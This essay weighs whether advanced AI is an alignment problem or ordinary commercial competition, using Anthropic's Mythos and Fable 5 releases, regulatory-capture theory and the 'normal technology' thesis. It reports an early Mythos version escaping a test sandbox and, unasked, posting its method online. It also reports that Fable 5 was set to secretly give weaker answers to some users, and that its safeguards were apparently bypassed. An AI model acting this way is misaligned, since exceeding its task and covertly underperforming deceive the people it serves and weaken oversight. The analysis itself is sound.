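# Advanced AI as an alignment problem or as ordinary commercial competition

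## What the two framings claim

People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence disagree about what kind of event it is. One view is that it is ordinary commercial competition, in which companies release a new product, rivals copy it, prices fall, and governments deal with the monopolies, accidents and lost jobs as they did with railways and electricity. The other view is that it is an alignment problem, so the first task is to make very capable systems do what people intend, and competition between companies matters mainly because it may leave too little time to do this. Many people hold a mix of the two views, and they often interpret the same event in opposite ways.

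For example, on April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make it generally available because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and published the prices they would pay afterwards.

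Some observers accepted the stated reason. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, Mythos Preview was the first major language model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, whose developer delayed general release for fear of social harm. The newsletter found the company's case credible, although the fear over GPT-2 had proved overblown. An outside test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with early access, supports part of that case. The model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 per cent of the time, while no model before April 2025 could complete them at all. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, which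 reports this result, still judges the danger more limited than Anthropic had implied.

Others saw product strategy. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus described an old routine of "Scare, hype, release". The writer and investor Om Malik (2026) called it "controlled revelation", meaning that Anthropic could defend every claim but chose which truths to show, and in what order, so that the whole picture served the company. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, was somewhere in between. In Thompson and Sharp's *Myth and Mythos*, he granted that the company's history gave reason for cynicism, but pointed out that the wolf does eventually come in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

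Later events fit both readings. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Mythos, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that certain requests to Fable 5 about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and distillation go to an older, weaker model instead. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It is a cheap way to copy a rival's product, so a safeguard against it may protect Anthropic's sales as well as the public. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the four-month delay in broad access to Mythos as a safety measure. According to a Russian news item on his remarks, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), he said that distillation is no serious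 commercial threat and that he worries instead about a copy with the dangerous abilities and none of the safeguards. His statement cannot settle what Anthropic's motives were, but a company can profit from a precaution that is also warranted, and its motives reveal little about how dangerous the model is.

### Definitions

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these three features in 1995. Electricity qualifies because homes, offices and factories came to depend on it, generators and motors improved for decades, and it made inventions such as the radio possible. A platform transition is a narrower change, in which companies start building their products on a new main computing system, as they did with the PC, the web and the smartphone. It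 mostly raises questions about who owns the new platform and on what terms others may use it.

Alignment in the narrow sense means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Understanding AI recounts an incident from the testing of Mythos Preview in which researchers asked an early version to break out of a sealed test environment and send a message to one of them. It did, and it also posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked for. Only the posting was a failure of alignment. The danger Anthropic gave as its reason for holding the model back is largely different, since a model that breaks into a bank on a criminal's instructions does what its user wants, though not what its maker wants. Alignment in the wide sense also covers markets and institutions, and aims to keep an economy transformed by AI working for human ends, even where every system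 obeys its owner.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the market price doesn't include it. If a subscriber used an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients would bear the harm, and the subscription price would not reflect it.

A discontinuity is a change much faster or larger than the earlier trend predicts. The hacking result for Mythos Preview rose from nothing to 73 per cent in about a year. This may be steady progress even though it looks like a discontinuity, because a steadily improving model can go from failing nearly all tasks of a given difficulty to passing most of them in a short time.

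### Two questions, four positions

Arguments about AI often conflate two questions. The first is whether AI breaks with past trends, and the second is whether the main problem is keeping control of AI or the conduct of companies and markets. People hold all four combinations of answers, including some who expect a break but worry mainly about markets.

The best-known pairing is a break with a loss of control. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos on AI. The first, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that superintelligent systems would disempower or wipe out humanity, and calls for states to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. The second, by the investor Marc Andreessen, also predicts a very large change, in which intelligence, energy and abundance feed one another's growth. His view counts as a break because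 of the outcome he foresees, though he expects to reach it in steady increments. He trusts markets to bring it about and worries about collusion between business and the state. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes his charge that some chief executives want rules that would create a cartel of approved AI vendors. The third manifesto, from the Distributed AI Research Institute, fits the scheme less well because it focuses on present power and injustice, whatever the trend.

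Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and the internet, so it will cause the kinds of problems that markets and regulators have faced before. But gradual change can also end in a loss of control. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, people could lose their influence step by step as AI takes over the work that made institutions depend on them.

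In 2020, Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, sorted thinking in the field into three perspectives. In the first, AI takes the form of one or a few superintelligent agents; in the second, a varied ecology of systems and services; and in the third, a general-purpose technology that changes economies, armies and politics even where no single system is very powerful. Dafoe thought AI could still be dangerous under the third perspective. The combustion engine brought suburban sprawl, a new kind of warfare and climate change, and no one person or company was to blame for any of them. He argued that competition can erode anything people value that gets in the way of winning.

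| | Main problem: keeping control | Main problem: conduct of companies and markets |
|---|---|---|
| **AI breaks with past trends** | MIRI: superintelligent systems escape human control | Andreessen: AI brings abundance unless rules stifle it or shelter a few vendors |
| **AI continues past trends** | Gradual disempowerment; Dafoe on competition wearing away human values | Narayanan and Kapoor: monopolies, lost jobs and unsafe products, which regulation can catch up with |

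Much confusion also comes from mixing description, forecast and prescription. Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing contained all three. It described what the model had found, forecast that such abilities would soon spread to less careful actors, and concluded, among other things, that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. A reader could accept the description and the forecast but reject that conclusion because they worry about a race for the lead. Writers with different interests can also agree on a prescription. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson, who writes about business strategy, accepted that the cautious roll-out was justified, much as Willison had on security grounds.

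### Whether AI is normal

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) claims that the most urgent arguments about AI policy are really about whether AI is normal. In May 2026 he found much evidence that it is. Three and a half years after ChatGPT launched, economic growth in the United States was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. He adds that new technologies normally go through a period of dangerous disorder before regulation catches up, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining. He contrasts this view with the belief that AI will soon write its own successors, each better at the job than the last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of reaching that point by 2028 at 60 per cent.

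Derek Thompson's claim is a good explanation of disputes about when to regulate AI. If AI resembles coal mining, a government can wait for accidents and then legislate, but if systems soon improve themselves, it may be too late by then. The claim explains much less about what the rules should be. MIRI and Andreessen agree that AI is far from normal, but MIRI wants development halted or tightly restricted, while Andreessen wants it left unrestricted.

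Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement about normality to philosophies of technological change. They divide the debate into transformationalists, who think that advanced AI will remake society, and skeptics, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think this outcome is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but predict a different trajectory, while strong skeptics think such forecasts have little value. Fisher and Severini argue that everyone in the debate has to take a position on three matters: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we could recognise it; how far ahead one can sensibly predict technology; and whether innovation speeds up, holds steady or stalls.

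Fisher and Severini give a simple model of the last of these. Let *B* be the growth of bottlenecks, the obstacles to progress that arise as the world becomes more complex, and *I* the growth of the innovations that overcome them. If *B* > *I*, each advance is harder than the one before and progress stagnates. If *B* = *I*, progress continues at a steady rate. If *B* < *I*, each advance makes the next one easier and growth keeps accelerating.

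It is hard to tell from past data whether technological growth will keep accelerating or level off. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees an exponential curve in the history of technology, while the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply before levelling off. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent, but use in the United States is now around 92 per cent.

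Fisher and Severini conclude that these questions may never have full answers. That goes further than their evidence, a January 2025 reading of what prominent people have written. The balance of *B* and *I* is at least partly an empirical question, and they cite economists who have tried to estimate how fast new ideas are becoming harder to find. They have better grounds for warning that belief in the transformation makes it more likely, because companies and states that think it inevitable have strong reason to race for first place.

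### Three comparisons and five tests

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, the computer engineer Masoud Makrehchi (2025) proposes using three comparisons together rather than choosing between a break and continuity. AI resembles nuclear technology in its risks, because some failures would be catastrophic and irreversible. But nuclear fission needs rare materials, whereas anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it, so controls in the style of arms treaties may be too slow. AI resembles the Industrial Revolution in its economic effects, with long-run growth, short-run shocks, and gains whose distribution depends more on institutions than on machines. It also resembles earlier computing platforms, which many people came to use while a few companies controlled their production.

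Makrehchi expects ordinary governance to cope with most uses of AI and wants separate preparations for the extreme ones. To detect a change of regime he proposes five tests:

1. **Forecastability.** Do simple formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources that went into it keep working? Abrupt failure across many fields would suggest a break.
2. **Self-improvement.** Do AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight?
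3. **Governance.** Do audits, trial attacks and incident reports reduce harm, or does harm grow faster than oversight?
4. **Resources.** Do computing power, energy and data still limit progress?
5. **Absorption.** Do labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, or does change overwhelm them within months?

These tests usefully point to observable signs, but Makrehchi sets no thresholds, and some of the tests could miss the event they are meant to catch. The first would not flag a system whose capabilities grew predictably to a level at which people lost control of it. The second applies only where human oversight is absent, so it would miss a large acceleration of research under nominal supervision. Anthropic evidently takes that possibility seriously, though the precaution it has taken is not evidence that the loop has begun. After its stock-market debut in November 2026, the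 company announced that it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The Mythos case already provides some evidence on the governance test. Anthropic published detailed descriptions of flaws only after the software's maintainers had repaired them. But by May 22, the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that checking and patching them had become the slow part of the work. According to Stratechery, someone also apparently got around Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its release. Defenders had a head start of about two months between the announcement and the general release, which on these figures was too short to repair everything they found.

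## The case that AI is another round of commercial competition

Technology analysts tend to ask who will still make money from AI once every rival has it, as they did with the PC and the smartphone. They doubt it will be the companies that train the models, because a frontier model is very expensive to build, competitors match it within months, and customers can easily switch suppliers. They expect lasting profits to go to companies that own something scarcer, such as advanced chips, exclusive data, an existing channel to millions of buyers, or a direct relationship with the customer. On this view, a frontier developer that restricts its own product in the name of safety is also trying to escape a business with poor prospects for profit.

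### Why models may become commodities

In *AI eats the world*, the independent analyst Benedict Evans (2026) describes generative AI as the latest platform transition, after mainframes, PCs, the web and smartphones. These transitions come every ten to fifteen years. Investment and new companies move to the new platform, and the previous winner can lose its power without losing its old market, as Microsoft did when smartphones made the PC matter less. Evans grants that the sums are larger this time. The four largest cloud companies planned to invest about $700 billion in 2026, more than twice what the world's telecoms industry invests in a year. But he points out that the earlier transitions also looked totally different from everything before them.

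Evans's central claim concerns commoditisation, the process by which rival products become interchangeable and compete only on price. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he argued that about half a dozen organisations offer models of similar ability and overtake one another every few weeks. None of them has a network effect, an advantage that grows with the number of users. Windows had one, because developers wrote software for the system nearly everyone used, and people bought Windows machines because nearly all the software ran on them. Competitors could not break in however much they spent. A chatbot that remembers its user is harder to leave, but it doesn't become more useful to that user as more people join.

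Evans also doubts that the companies that survive would gain much power. The Taiwanese company TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips, yet it has little influence over the products that run on them, because nobody writes apps for TSMC. Mobile networks are a trillion-dollar industry, but other companies built the services that people use on their phones and took the profits. If models follow the same pattern, they will become infrastructure, and the money will go to whoever invents the applications. Evans calls this a provisional thesis.

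Narayanan and Akash Kapur give the economic reasoning in *Up the Stack*. Suppose two companies sell identical output that costs *c* per unit to produce. If one charges a price *p* > *c*, the other can charge slightly less and take every customer, so the first must cut its price in turn. The undercutting stops only at *p* = *c*, where each sale covers the computing it uses but leaves nothing to repay the cost of training the model. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox. Most real markets avoid it because products differ, capacity is short or sellers collude. Narayanan and Kapur think the sale of raw model output meets the conditions for the paradox unusually well, because public benchmarks show buyers how similar the models are and simple software lets them switch suppliers.

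Higher sales would not make up for low profit margins. Narayanan and Kapur start from an estimate that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To earn that back over five years at a net margin of 5 per cent, the industry would need yearly revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. The larger figure is about a quarter of the world's current annual output.

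The commercial case depends on rival models staying close in quality. For now demand exceeds supply, so developers can charge what their models are worth to customers, though Evans expects that power to fade. Models also sometimes differ in quality. Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery that when he first tried Fable 5, it made rival models "feel small and dumb". Evans says his view could fail if models learned continuously from use, so that more users meant a better product, or if private data gave a developer a large advantage. Narayanan and Kapur mention a third possibility, that a company's AI improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up, but they consider it highly implausible. The commercial case therefore assumes that AI will not improve itself that fast, which is one of the main technical disputes about AI, and it would fail if that assumption proved wrong.

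### Thompson's argument about Anthropic

In June 2026 Thompson used this reasoning to explain Anthropic's conduct, including conduct that Anthropic says is motivated by safety. He begins with the commoditisation of AI models. Chip and memory makers have gained most from AI so far because computing power is scarce. Anthropic and OpenAI, meanwhile, lose money on their leading models. Developers, mostly in China, soon distil these into open models that they offer for much less. If the open models become good enough, Anthropic and OpenAI may never cover their costs.

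Thompson argues that AI developers need direct contact with the people who use their products. He expects this to be the most valuable position once computing power is plentiful, as it always has been. Software companies can replace a developer that only supplies them with a model, but a developer that offers the software itself keeps the customer. Narayanan and Kapur describe the same move and suggest that an AI "digital worker" in every team of a company could pick up so much unwritten knowledge that the company would find it very hard to stop using it.

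In an essay that Thompson quotes at length, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, advises companies to keep their working methods, accumulated knowledge and private tests in their own systems, so that they can change the underlying model without losing what those systems have learned. He warns that if a few models take all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". He compares this to the first phase of globalisation, when national output looked healthy while outsourcing hollowed out entire industrial economies. Thompson answers that globalisation went ahead anyway, so the outcome Nadella warns against may happen too. Microsoft has much to lose if model developers replace business software and much to gain if customers treat models as interchangeable, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because they suit Anthropic should discount Nadella's for the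 same reason.

Developers increasingly improve their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Thompson thinks that records of real work are the most powerful material for this training, and that their value helps explain why subscriptions are so cheap. He cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 plan bought $8,000 worth of use of Anthropic's Claude, or $14,000 worth of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. More work done through Claude yields more data for improving it, and those improvements attract more work.

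Thompson and Evans disagree about how strong that circle is. If it is strong, it is the self-reinforcing advantage that Evans cannot find, and models will not stay interchangeable. Evans replies that most people use chatbots too little to generate much of an advantage, since 80 per cent of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. But that figure describes consumers. It is weak evidence about programmers who work with a model all day, and they matter more to Anthropic's business.

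Thompson's main claim is that each of Anthropic's safety policies also helps its business, which he calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". He expects the company to offer its models' best abilities through its own products, restrict the API that other companies use to build on those models, and give safety as the reason.

### The Fable 5 launch

Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June, just over a week after confidentially filing papers for a stock-market listing. At the same time, it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, even when a business reached them through another company's cloud. Many businesses had until then relied on zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing. Anthropic let them keep those terms only for older models, so they had to give up some privacy to use its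 best model.

Anthropic said it kept the records because some attacks are spread over many requests and can't be detected from any single exchange. It promised to log every time a person looked at the records, to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases, and never to train models on them. Thompson objected that nothing held Anthropic to the last promise, whereas storing the records with a third party might have. He suspected that the company would eventually use the data unless customers left in large numbers. A US directive took Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. The retention rule was still in force when the model returned on July 1, as Lutkus (2026) noted in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*.

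Anthropic reversed direction in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a system that lets businesses store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still scans the records for signs of misuse, but the alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. The company also denied that it had ever wanted the data for training.

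A company that wanted the data for training would have tried to keep it, but Anthropic gave it up and kept the monitoring, which its stated reason required. This favours Anthropic's account of the policy over Thompson's suspicion, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Thompson expected Anthropic to take the data only if customers put up with the rule, and many did not. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes a retreat under pressure from business customers, and The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor with no retention until the new system was ready, which counts against the safety reason because Anthropic maintained that effective detection required stored records. The old rule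 remains the default for everyone else, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

The other disputed policy was harder to find because it appeared in one paragraph of the system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety and abilities. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording. If a user asked for help building frontier language models, such as with training systems or AI chip design, Fable 5 would deliberately give a weaker answer without telling them. Anthropic planned to do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or giving it a small amount of extra training. The company expected the policy to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

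Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the reason as fear of speeding up other developers who may build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. The company said it was unsure how serious this risk was. It added that its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

The reaction was fierce, even from some people who usually side with Anthropic. Goldman (2026) collected the objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy had greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify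 monopolistic behavior". Within two days Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible, and such requests now go openly to Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic kept the limit itself, and Willison wrote that the company should drop it altogether.

Howard's objection is the hardest to answer. If the aim was to slow all AI research, a sincere company would have limited its own use too. If the aim was to keep research away from careless developers, the limit was badly targeted, because it depended on what users asked for, regardless of their safeguards. Thompson concluded that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models. Anthropic never wrote that, but its rule restricted every outsider as though it were true.

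Neither a grave danger nor a threat to its sales explains why Anthropic hid this limit, because it openly redirected requests about cyberattacks, biology and distillation. The contents list of the revised system card still has a heading that refers to "competitive use safeguards". This suggests that people at Anthropic saw the limit partly as a defence against competitors, although the phrase may only echo the clause in the terms of service. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allows that Anthropic may have had both motives. It calls the company's wish to keep rivals from building frontier models with Fable legitimate, but treats the secrecy as a serious mistake.

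### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company's own restrictions can hold rivals back only while its model is better than the alternatives available to them, but a law can protect the company for much longer. This is why critics of Anthropic speak of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over the rules that they serve the industry instead of the public.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle offered an explanation of how such rules win support. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists backed the ban on moral grounds, which gave politicians a reason they could state in public. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial interest in keeping the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not need to cooperate or even like each other. Yandle argued that rules with both kinds of support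 are especially likely to pass and to last.

The Baptists can be right under this theory. In the 1970s American environmental groups had good reason to want less sulphur in the air. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted new power stations to install equipment that cleans exhaust gases, whatever coal they burned, because otherwise many stations would have bought cleaner coal from the West. The rules that followed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 reduced pollution, but at a higher cost than necessary. The commercial interest was visible in the form of the rule, which is also where to look for it in other cases.

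Marc Andreessen applied the scheme to AI in 2023. In his version, the Baptists are reformers who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are chief executives whom he accuses of wanting a cartel. The best-known use of the argument was a reply to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay that Jack Clark of Anthropic published in October 2025. Clark compared people today to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI, Clark wrote, find real creatures that they do not fully understand. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, and he blamed the company for a rush of state laws that, in his view, harmed startups.

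Under Yandle's theory, we can check this charge by looking at the form of law Anthropic supported. The company had endorsed California's SB 53, which the state's governor signed a few weeks before the exchange. The law's central duty, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, falls on frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Dario Amodei pointed to that threshold in his answer to Sacks. A company that wanted shelter from startups would have sought rules that impose costs on every firm, because large firms can bear them more easily. This law put the main burden on Anthropic and a handful of rivals of similar or greater size, so it fits the charge poorly as Sacks made it. A weaker version of the charge is more plausible, because Anthropic already published such a plan, so the law required little new work from it while obliging its large competitors to publish one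 too. Sacks's profession also has an interest, since investors in young AI companies generally gain from light regulation.

Some people who want stricter regulation also believe that talk of catastrophe serves the industry. An essay in the British magazine Prospect, written after a junior researcher left Anthropic in 2026 warning of human extinction, argues that the companies have set the terms of the debate by presenting their products as almost beyond human understanding. It quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and fears that lawmakers will regulate an imagined future and neglect the power companies already have. Sacks and Stilgoe agree that fear helps the companies, but Sacks thinks it leads to too much law and Stilgoe thinks it leads to law about the wrong things, so the charge of self-interest can't settle which of them is right.

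### What a motive can show

A company's motives may reveal little about how dangerous its model is, but they affect how strongly its warnings count as evidence. If *D* means the danger is real and *W* means the company issues a warning, then by Bayes' rule the odds of danger after the warning are the odds before it multiplied by P(*W* | *D*) / P(*W* | not *D*). If the company would profit from the warning either way, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the ratio is close to 1, so the warning should barely change a reader's opinion. It would be evidence against the danger only if the company were *less* likely to warn of a real danger than of an imaginary one, and few cynics claim that. Readers who distrust Anthropic have to look at other evidence, such as the British government's tests of Mythos Preview.

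Unlike the cynics, Thompson thinks that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about superintelligence. He argues that their approach works so well because this belief attracts talented researchers and lets the company serve its mission and its business at the same time. He compares Anthropic with Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for users and has often been right. But he also finds the sincerity frightening. People can decline to buy a phone, whereas Anthropic is trying to build something that might rival the power of states, and people who are sure of their good intentions can justify a great deal. His analysis, one of the best-known commercial analyses of Anthropic, therefore doesn't support the hope that AI is an ordinary product.

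Further statements from Anthropic will not settle whether belief or strategy guides it. Clark (2026) said in an Oxford lecture, published as *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, that slowing AI development would likely be good if the world could coordinate it, and that commercial and geopolitical rivalry was drowning out the larger dangers. He may well mean it, but the statement commits Anthropic to nothing until others agree, and a slowdown that bound everyone would also stop its rivals from overtaking it.

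A company's conduct is more informative when safety and profit conflict. Pauses and shelved releases are examples, provided that the company gave something up. It is hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up by delaying the release of Mythos, because a company that cannot serve everyone loses less by holding a model back. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when it had enough computing capacity.

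It also matters whether a company accepts the limits it puts on others. The Fable 5 rule on model-building failed this test in June. Anthropic's later 14-day wait before using newly trained AI for research is a small step towards passing it. In legislation, Anthropic could do the equivalent by supporting rules that burden it more than its competitors, such as strict liability for harm done by the most capable model on the market while Anthropic sells that model.

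A company's decision to lift a restriction can reveal as much about its motives as its decision to impose one. Anthropic described the safeguards on Fable 5 as stricter than ideal and promised to narrow them, above all in biology and chemistry, where the model at first passed most questions to Opus 4.8. Once freely available models can answer the same questions equally well, Fable's refusals protect nobody, and a company that believed in its safety reasons would lift the restriction. Thompson's prediction about the API can be tested in a similar way. If Anthropic withdraws abilities from the API and sells them only inside its own products, safety could justify the change if those products allow monitoring that the API does not. If the same monitoring would work on both, Anthropic more likely wants the customers for itself.

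## The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They focus on how fast AI can change society, whereas commercial analysts mostly ask who will profit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect profound change, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

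Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They chose the word to oppose the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They use it to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. They regard their prediction as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. They also don't claim to know what comes after the world they describe. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, could have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen electricity or computers.

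### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from laboratory to society into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products through firms, professions and households. AI changes the economy mainly during diffusion, so rapid invention need not bring rapid economic change.

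A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with a legal research tool. The invention is a new language model, which may be good enough to pass the American bar exam. The innovation is a research tool that runs on the model. Its maker has to stop it from citing court cases that don't exist, which has already embarrassed lawyers who relied on chatbots. Diffusion begins when individual lawyers try the tool and learn which answers they can trust. Firms take much longer to change how they train juniors, check work and charge for it. Courts also take much longer to decide what they will accept, and a better model does little to speed them up, although it helps the toolmaker.

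For his World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan split diffusion into early use and later adaptation, and gave each stage its own measures and obstacles:

| Stage | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Studies of how much a product improves people's work | Models can do a task but not do it reliably |
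| Diffusion: early use | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Diffusion: adaptation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and professional norms change slowly |

Slow diffusion can also hold back innovation, because some products improve only through use. The program AlphaZero took only hours to learn games such as chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learn through practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because their makers could expand each round of road testing only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so he expects more of its progress to resemble that of self-driving cars.

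### Tests, capability and power

A bar exam result is a poor guide to a model's usefulness, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Researchers say such a test lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what people want to judge. The other problem is reliability. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time.

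Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records company Epic found it accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a rebuttal by the blogger and physician Scott Alexander and his colleagues, quotes the example in a long extract. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. They found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and they think safety is a major reason.

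Even a model that matches experts on their central task may not replace them. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points to projections that radiology will keep growing for decades. He knows of no task at which radiologists still clearly beat AI, and he suspects the explanation is that a job is more than the sum of its tasks.

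Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and they think power matters more anyway. In their view, people became powerful by mastering tools, and AI is another tool. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent. Chess is an exception, because a computer's speed is decisive and a human partner adds almost nothing, but they expect few real tasks to be like it.

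This leads to the testable predictions that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The reason is what statisticians call irreducible error. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the available evidence gives an event a probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the score averages (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Skill can remove only the first term. If *p* is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.6 averages 0.22, and one who correctly says 0.7 averages 0.21.

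The prediction holds only if human teams are already near that floor. Better evidence, such as improved polling, lowers the floor by pushing *p* towards 0 or 1. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but they expect human teams to benefit from better evidence too. If AI could find information in the same polls and news that no human team could find, its floor would be lower and the prediction would fail.

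### Who stays in control

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods of controlling AI that fall between sealing it off from the world and having people approve its every action. Audits can check a system before release, and monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. An operator can also give a system only the access it needs, a security rule called least privilege. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such controls out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable. More and more of people's work would then consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Narayanan compares this to the Industrial Revolution, which also redefined most work.

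In the risk section of their essay, which they reprinted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and its maker would redesign it. They argue that systems have to prove reliable on minor tasks before anyone trusts them with important ones, so a dangerously literal machine would never be given an important task. A deceptive system might pass the early tests and misbehave later. They accept that leading models already show some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

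"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. It says nuclear war is different because more observation is unlikely to settle the odds.

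### Workers can wait, attackers need not

Derek Thompson accepted the economic half of this case but rejected the safety half, because he thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary rules. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that the two halves rest on different arguments. Slow adoption limits job losses because employers have to buy products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before they can replace workers with AI. It doesn't limit misuse in the same way, because a criminal can use a chatbot without taking any of these steps.

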